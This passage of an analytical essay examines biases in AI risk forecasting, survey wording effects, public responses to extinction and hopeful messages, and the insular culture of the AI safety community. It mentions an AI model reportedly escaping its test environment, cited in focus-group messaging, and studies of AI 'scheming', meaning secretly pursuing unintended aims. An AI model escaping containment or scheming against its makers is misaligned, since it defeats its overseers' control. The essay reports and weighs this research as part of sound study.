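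Other routes to the same outcome add to the total risk. If the five-step story above has a 33 percent chance, and another has a 20 percent chance if the first does not happen, the total risk is 46 percent. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter cites experiments in which people underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would occur. For example, if there are seven independent dangers at 10 percent each, the chance of at least one is 52 percent.

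A forecaster can check for this error by also splitting the good outcome into steps. Suppose people remain safe only if companies learn to control superintelligence, share the method, keep thieves from stealing their models, avoid a reckless race and keep all this up for decades. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of safety is 33 percent. A forecaster who split only the catastrophe, and got 33 percent for it, would put safety at 67 percent. The chances of catastrophe and safety must add up to 100 percent, so a forecaster who gets 33 percent for both has left out some routes or underrated some steps.

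The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't show how often people who estimate AI risk make this mistake. Reviewers who gave Carlsmith's factors lower values than he did may have been too cautious at every step, or they may have had better reasons. His method is useful because readers can see which factor causes the disagreement and argue about that one, which they can't do with a single overall P(doom).

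### Large numbers, fast growth and strange ideas

Scope insensitivity means that people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a study in which people said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups considered 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, and on average they offered $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have pictured one suffering bird and offered money to relieve the distress this caused them. If they react to human deaths in the same way, a catastrophe that kills eight billion people will not feel a thousand times worse than one that kills eight million.

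This bias affects how bad an outcome seems rather than how probable. It might lead a government to spend too little on preventing extinction even if every official estimated the probability correctly. It also applies to benefits. A treatment that saves ten million lives may excite people only slightly more than one that saves ten thousand.

People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites experiments going back to 1975, including one that found the error among highly educated people who knew about the bias. Suppose an AI can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After seven months it can handle two-hour tasks, and someone who expects it to keep gaining an hour every seven months would predict eleven-hour tasks after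 70 months. Ten doublings actually give 1,024 hours, or about half a working year.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many readers because they lack a sense of exponential growth. They want the public to demand more regulation, and they did not test whether people who are worse at exponential problems find the scenario less believable. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was far too low, partly because of a similar mistake about growth. This is more direct evidence, though it is not an experiment. Forecasters can also expect too much if they assume exponential growth will continue after its causes have run out.

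Dismissal of strange-sounding ideas is the hardest of these biases to study. Trippenbach and colleagues note that an AI takeover has no precedent in human experience, and think accepting the danger feels like "a leap of faith" to most people. They also suspect that science fiction makes serious warnings sound like plots about supervillains. But the availability heuristic predicts that science fiction films would make a takeover seem more likely. Researchers could test this by asking people how probable a takeover is before and after they watch such a film. Until someone does, neither believers nor sceptics can cite these films as evidence that the other side is biased.

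Most strange ideas are false, so Cegłowski's listener had good reason to distrust the visitors in robes. Readers who give less weight to an unfamiliar claim are making a mistake only if they give it less than its evidence deserves, and no experiment on AI has measured whether they do.

### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested whether people see extinction as uniquely bad. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Participants who chose the second difference were treating extinction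 as uniquely bad, presumably because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. In two versions, they tried to make people focus less on the victims, by replacing humans with zebras or by having the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. In another, they reminded participants that survivors could rebuild and have a long future. In a "utopia" version, they said that this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The table shows the share of people with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

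| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples of the British and American public were large, at 1,251 and 855 people. Most of the British results held up in America, except for the sterilisation version, whose effect in America was too small to rule out chance. The last column is much weaker evidence because it comes from 71 people whom Schubert and colleagues recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk. Only 65 of them gave the expected ranking.

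The majority's answer to the basic version doesn't necessarily reflect a bias. Going from no deaths to 80 percent of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80 percent to everyone, so someone who cares mainly about people alive now should find the first step worse. Schubert and colleagues still thought many participants had failed to consider the long-term consequences, because one short reminder changed so many answers. Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder could also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

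The utopia version is the most relevant to stories about AI because it has the ending of a salvation narrative. People who read it were far more likely to think extinction uniquely bad. In a separate study of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. So the hopes of AI enthusiasts can make the extinction that AI pessimists fear seem worse, and one person can consistently hold both the hope and the fear. These are judgments about how much humanity would lose. None of the experiments measured how likely people thought extinction was, and none mentioned AI as its cause, so they don't show that hope or fear distorts anyone's P(doom).

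### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast can depend on how the question is asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question in the survey, which ran in the autumn of 2023, was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Curves fitted to the answers put an even chance 34 years away for researchers who gave probabilities and 17 years away for those who gave numbers of years.

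An even larger gap appeared between tasks and occupations. The combined forecasts put the date by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task at 2047, and the date for every occupation at 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. By comparison, a year of news that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought the forecast for tasks forward by only 13 years.

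Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Respondents had also considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before they reached the question about all occupations. Thinking about a surgeon's work may have made them more realistic about obstacles, or it may have made the change harder to imagine. A newspaper could have accurately reported either 2047 or 2116 as the survey's result.

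The format of a question does not always affect people's forecasts. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. They asked some people for probabilities for fixed dates and others for dates for fixed probabilities. After they fitted curves to the answers, the median forecasts from the two formats did not differ significantly. But people who gave dates could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

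Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction in several ways, and depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the answers to one version, about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, had a median of 5 percent but a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers, so a campaigner who quotes the mean and a sceptic who quotes the median can both be reporting the survey accurately.

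The choice of respondents matters too. Before the discussion at a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their average answer was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Nobody can say how much of the gap each difference caused.

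Most researchers in the 2023 survey thought both good and bad outcomes were possible, which a question offering only salvation or catastrophe would not have shown. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

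The largest effect of format appeared in a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answers were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample the odds of familiar events, including a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin flip and a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

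The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. In a world of eight billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. But the organisers changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the result which one mattered. Karger said in the interview with Luisa Rodriguez that when the organisers later removed the smallest examples, several people chose the lowest number left. Those people may have meant only that the risk was very small.

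Percentages can also lead people to overstate a risk. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic that AI would not cause extinction, then put the chance that it would at about 15 percent. Everyday percentages mostly describe fairly common events, such as rain or an election win, so someone who thinks an event is unlikely may give a number far higher than what they believe.

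The result also makes other surveys of the public harder to interpret. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies in the United States and China, in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. An earlier version of that research, Coleman and Caviola (2023), reported that people thought the chance would have to be about 30 percent before preventing extinction became the highest priority. The 5 percent may not be a stable belief that people could act on, because the same figure fell to 1 in 15 million in the tournament survey. The gap between 5 and 30 percent therefore isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

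The question format might affect experts and superforecasters less. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, an employee of the institute suggested that most of the tournament's experts already had considered views and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. Another participant replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller for them and still change the debate. The experts' 3 percent for extinction from AI therefore has more thought behind it than the public's 2 percent, but when Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tested whether the new format would change the answers of experts or superforecasters.

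Researchers can compare the accuracy of different formats on rare events whose frequency they know, which they can't do for extinction. Karger tried this on Rodriguez during the interview by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The real figure was around 1 in 50,000, so the example raised the estimate and made it more accurate. Karger's colleagues had begun a larger experiment of the same kind and had collected forecasts from a few hundred people so far. If one format is reliably better for stings and lightning, it would be a reasonable choice for questions about AI, although lightning has a long record of past deaths and extinction has none.

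## What end-of-the-world beliefs and AI risk messages do to the public

Reading about extinction from AI makes people somewhat more worried about extinction, but it does not seem to make them less worried about the harm AI does now. Campaigners who have compared messages report that those about extinction motivate people to act less than those about other dangers from AI. There is little direct evidence that catastrophe or salvation narratives make the public reason worse, because nearly all the studies measured people's opinions, not how well they reasoned.

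### Who expects the world to end

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, studied beliefs about the end of the world in general, not only those about AI. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of the Americans surveyed agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. That doesn't mean a third expected human extinction, since many religious people expect God to replace this world with a better one.

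UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports on surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. The questionnaire measured five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or other supernatural forces will cause it, how much influence the believer has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers also asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures. The researchers tested these links only in the United States.

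People who leave the end to God resemble Hughes's fatalists. *Apocalypse Now?*, a University of California article about the survey (not the 2016 paper on catastrophe risk with the same title), quotes Billet as saying that people who expect the end soon "care deeply". This is more surprising, because earlier research had suggested that they care less about the future. People who felt they had some personal control over the outcome were also more willing to accept dramatic measures by governments. So someone who comes to believe that AI will soon kill everyone will not necessarily give up.

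Billet and his colleagues argue that apocalyptic beliefs affect how people confront real dangers, but their survey shows only a correlation. Wanting drastic action on climate change may lead people to expect a human-caused catastrophe. A third factor, such as an anxious temperament or distrust of governments, could also produce both the belief and the support for action. The researchers call the beliefs "uniquely predictive", meaning that the link remains after they control for other factors they measured, but factors they didn't measure could still explain it. To show cause and effect, they would have to change some people's beliefs about the end of the world and leave other people's alone.

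An older survey gives some reason to suspect that general anxiety affects how people estimate the risk of extinction. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. About a quarter put the chance of humans being wiped out within 100 years at 50 percent or more. People who gave higher chances also tended to worry more about their own lives, including their health, work and families. The correlation was fairly weak (0.23), but evidence about asteroids or nuclear war can't easily explain why people would worry more about their own lives.

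The older survey also found less sign that fear leads to action. Of the people who put extinction at 50 percent or more, 60 percent agreed that the future looks grim and that people should therefore look after themselves and those they love, compared with 44 percent of everyone else. They were also more likely to believe in a final conflict between good and evil, at 58 percent against 29. But about the same share of each group, 77 and 78 percent, agreed that people must transform their way of life to create a better future. That statement is so easy to accept that it could hardly have separated them. Randle and Eckersley also did not ask what would cause the extinction. If people who blame humans want more action and people who expect divine judgment want less, the difference might not show up in a survey that mixes them.

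Billet also told DW, the German broadcaster, that people who expect a utopia after the apocalypse, and who believe their own actions matter to it, can tolerate threats that distress others. Such a belief might help someone look at bad news calmly, or it might make the news seem less urgent than it is. Billet's remark is about how people cope and doesn't address whether they judge the threats accurately.

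### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard's complaint that warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI already does is an old one. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the complaint into causal steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fear of extinction.

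Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

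Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

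| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised fear of extinction by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five of the six results for immediate harms were in the opposite direction to the critics' prediction, but only one, an increase of 0.18, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

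The exception is the fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction (adjusted p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and testing 69 false hypotheses at the 5 percent level would produce three or four false positives on average. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is still possible. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points.

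People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading a few frightening headlines did not change that order. In a University of Zurich news article, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. That conclusion is more careful than the paper's title, and the care is warranted because people read the headlines only once and answered straight away. Years of such headlines might have a different effect.

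People rating risks also don't have to choose between them. A person can give both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings must give up one on hiring software to add one on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

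Government decisions in late 2023, after extinction had been in the news for months, give mixed evidence on whether such warnings draw attention away from other harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit focused largely on extreme risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Neither decision shows what officials would have done if nobody had warned about extinction.

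### A talk at Harvard

A longer argument might have more effect than a headline, which takes seconds to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a test of this in March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

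About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it, and newcomers' answers changed the most.

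| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew a lot about the arguments and people who knew little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the estimates of those who knew little were higher. The estimates of those who knew a lot fell, but only two people account for the fall, so it may mean nothing.

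The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little before. People whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But someone swayed by a good speaker would also feel surer afterwards, so greater confidence does not show whether the audience weighed the arguments well.

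The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after a talk by a sceptic or an hour of talking among themselves. The audience was self-selected, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker. Soares co-wrote the study, so he was measuring the effect of his own talk on behalf of a cause he leads. Because people picked from ranges, a change from 59 to 61 percent would have moved someone into the next range and been counted as a rise of 20 points.

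The change was modest, even if the talk caused all of it. A listener who goes from 50.5 to 56.9 percent is treating the talk as evidence about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That could be too much weight or too little. Careful reasoners who expect a talk to be persuasive should already have allowed for that, so their estimates should not drift in a predictable direction over many talks by both believers and sceptics. One talk by one side cannot show whether real audiences' estimates drift predictably.

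### Which messages lead people to act

Campaigners have reason to study these reactions because they want people to sign petitions and write to politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to.

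Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes it as the weakest theme in every demographic group. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change a theme's average considerably. One message, in which a user says that an AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

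Trippenbach, the lead author, works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues want regulation that also protects against catastrophe, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to do badly, but they did have a strategy to recommend. Their method measures which of four messages people prefer, so it can't show whether even the most preferred one would lead anyone to take political action, such as writing a letter. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

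The paper's main explanation for why extinction messages did poorly is that people push away reminders of death, though the researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Other explanations fit equally well. People may consider extinction unlikely, or they may believe in the danger but think a petition would do nothing about it.

In a British trial in March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports the results. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone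 and alone does not show which harm led people to sign. The founder was arguing against extinction as a campaign message, and Social Change Lab also studies messages to help campaigners, according to its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

Extinction came last in both America and Britain. Jobs came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain, so the ranking of the other themes depends on the country, the wording or the method. The newer *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, suggests that the order of topics within a message could matter too. In focus groups held in July and August, the firm found that a message in favour of safety rules worked with both conservatives and liberals when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to recent incidents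 such as the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment, and only afterwards to future catastrophes. There was no control group, so the results are a source of ideas more than a measurement.

The results count against the view that the public finds stories of doom irresistible. Coxon's warnings spread very widely, but the number of people who see a message is a poor guide to how many will act on it. The results do not show that extinction is improbable, because people also respond weakly to some well-established dangers, and a message can fail because its subject is remote from daily life.

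### Gloomy messages about climate change

Researchers have tested frightening messages about climate change on a much larger scale. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was to make people feel negative emotions about the climate, and another was to have them write a letter to a member of a future generation. A control group read a passage from a work of literature.

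The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They also offered people the dull task of searching for particular combinations of digits. For each page a person completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any of the other ten approaches. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

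The letter to a future generation raised support for climate policies more than any other approach, but it also reduced tree planting, so gloom may not be what discouraged people from planting. The approaches that reduced planting took the longest to complete, and people who had spent more time on the survey may have wanted to finish. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, some still reduced planting while five others increased it, so boredom probably explains part of the result.

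The study gives some reason to expect that a frightening message about AI might be widely shared but do little to encourage harder kinds of action. The comparison is loose, because participants' belief in climate change already averaged about 86 out of 100, and most had heard about it for years. Many people have heard much less about extinction from AI, and the newcomers at Harvard changed their minds most.

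### Tests of hopeful messages

Researchers have paid less attention to salvation narratives. Hoes and Gilardi included a group who read about AI's benefits, but the effect sizes they discuss are for the extinction headlines. Their design could also test whether stories of AI curing disease make people less concerned about bias or extinction.

The closest thing to a test of salvation stories is a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults on how to win public support for AI, described in Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). A fairly modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service persuaded people more than "dramatic visions" of AI transforming society, across age groups and political divides. Teneo is a communications consultancy that was looking for arguments in favour of AI, so its interest is the reverse of the campaigners', but both found that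 people responded more to everyday matters than to the fate of humanity.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's study at Oxford, compared the responses of 1,200 Americans who read about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. Fear raised people's estimates of the danger the most and was a major reason for supporting a pause in AI development. The hopeful version increased support for regulation the most, partly because it convinced people that regulation could work. Both fear and hope made people more inclined to read and talk about the subject. The hope in this study was that people could prevent a disaster, not that AI will deliver humanity from poverty and death.

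Information about ordinary benefits can also change people's minds for days. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which workers read expert commentary, none of it promising salvation, on how AI might affect society. When the researchers asked again days later, the workers' opinions had shifted. Those who had been sceptical of AI in government became more supportive after reading that it could make decisions more accurate and consistent. They learned from information that went against their earlier views, which people who treat a claim as prophecy do not do.

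### Changed opinions and worse reasoning

A person who becomes more afraid of AI after reading about it may be reasoning badly or well. To tell which, researchers need to know how much the evidence should have changed that person's fear, or to show that something irrelevant affected it.

An experiment on storytelling comes close to the second kind of test. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised their concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. The researchers measured concern, which can reasonably increase when someone imagines what a harm is like, even if they don't think it any more likely. The stronger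 response to individual stories is therefore not necessarily a mistake, although statistics are normally better evidence of how common a harm is. The finding applies equally to hopeful stories, such as one about a single child whom an AI-designed drug has cured.

*It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) tested how people respond to evidence that humanity will end, though the evidence was not about AI. In the first two of its five studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than people who did not. In the other three, the researchers prompted thoughts of symbolic immortality, the idea of living on through something that outlasts one's own life. These thoughts made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. Because the thoughts had no bearing on whether the evidence was sound,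 the added resistance is a sign of distorted reasoning. If this effect carries over to AI, people who hope to live on through humanity's future may find evidence of extinction harder to accept and so underestimate the danger.

Warnings about AI can also have little effect. In March 2024, researchers told some Americans that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, and gave others a date of 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that even the 2026 date did little to worry respondents, and one of the researchers, Anil Menon, called their beliefs "stubborn". They may have ignored good evidence or sensibly declined to change their plans over one paragraph in a survey. Either way, a near date in a prediction such as *AI 2027* may frighten the public less than critics suppose.

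A better experiment would give one group a catastrophe story about AI, another a salvation story and a third a story on some other subject. Everyone would then see the same test result from an AI laboratory and be told how probable that result was if AI was dangerous and if it was safe. Someone who put the danger at 10 percent should raise that estimate to about 31 percent after a result four times as probable if AI is dangerous, and lower it to about 3 percent after a result four times as probable if it is safe. If readers of the catastrophe story responded properly to the first result and ignored the second, the story would have distorted their reasoning. Readers of the salvation story might make the opposite mistake. The researchers could also ask all three groups to forecast AI developments over the following six months and compare how accurate the groups were.

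## What observers have reported from inside AI safety groups and AI companies

Observers describe AI safety as a small, close community in which funding, friendship and belief overlap, and some critics say they suffered for disagreeing with it. Observers also report habits that prophetic movements usually lack, such as paying people to argue against the community's central belief. AI companies have had quasi-religious moments too, some of them hopeful. But nobody has measured whether people in these groups reason worse than people in other fields, so the reports mostly show how their reasoning could become distorted.

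### How the AI safety community forms its views

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They analysed four of its activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

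Ahmed and colleagues say that recruiting and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other forum members have posted. Real careers, they say, follow much the same path. Members end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, which spreads the community's ideas well beyond it.

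The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes the AI safety community as sustained by a "spiral of reproduced urgency". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests how such a spiral could work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the magazine that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Many researchers therefore post their results on LessWrong or discuss them with people they already know. Fewer outsiders then examine the work, so expecting AGI soon reduces scrutiny of the research behind that expectation.

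Researchers also have a good reason to avoid journals, because publication is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now share papers before peer review, so the safety community is more unusual for its social closeness. Many of the community's members in the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and date within the same circle, according to Transformer. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must first win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

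One group of researchers has warned that this closeness could affect studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues aims its makers did not intend. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of these studies, and people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The group compared these studies to ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could talk saw language in the apes' gestures. So hope can mislead a close community as easily as fear can.

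But shared values and tight networks are common in small fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe the AI safety community in depth and not to cover parallel communities, including the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present harms. So their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than those communities.

### What dissent has cost

The best-known internal critics are Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticises the field's ideas and does not report observations of its members. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that technology could give rise to far better, posthuman lives; that people should maximise total wellbeing; and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

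These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach technological maturity. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology would therefore fall in the same category as extinction. Under this definition, the catastrophe narrative depends on the salvation narrative, because missing out on utopia is part of the disaster. Two people with the same expectations could give different P(doom) figures if only one counted a peaceful, low-technology future as doom.

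Cremer and Kemp thought few people outside the field would accept all three beliefs, but added that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong. They also complained that the field preferred research on building AI safely to stopping or delaying it. That complaint no longer applies to at least part of the field, since Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. In a later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp also wrote that the approach suits elites who are adding to the risk.

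The paper's reception is more direct evidence of how the community handles dissent. Cremer and Kemp have said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some senior scholars tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified. They also said that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments and improved it. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied publicly that he was sorry about their experience and would like to fund more criticism of this kind.

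This is one episode, and the account comes mainly from the people who felt wronged. Others in the movement have said that they keep their criticisms private. Such self-censorship is hard to measure, since nobody can count the articles that people were too afraid to write. But a critic who treats a shortage of examples as proof that the silencing works well is making an unfalsifiable claim, which is the first mark of prophecy.

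A community can also narrow its range of views without silencing anyone. In *casebash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, casebash reacted to news that three people had left the same AI research organisation to found a start-up. The writer accepted that forecasting groups need people with different views to counter bias, but thought they should be more careful about whom they hire, in case colleagues less worried about AI use what they learn to speed it up. If the groups did this by hiring only worried people, their forecasts would agree more, but the agreement would be weaker evidence.

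### When groups break down

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) examines groups in which things went badly wrong. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people associated with various groups in or near it. Brennan knew many of them personally, which made them more open but Brennan less independent. The community as a whole struck Brennan as "remarkably functional", but it had hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless.

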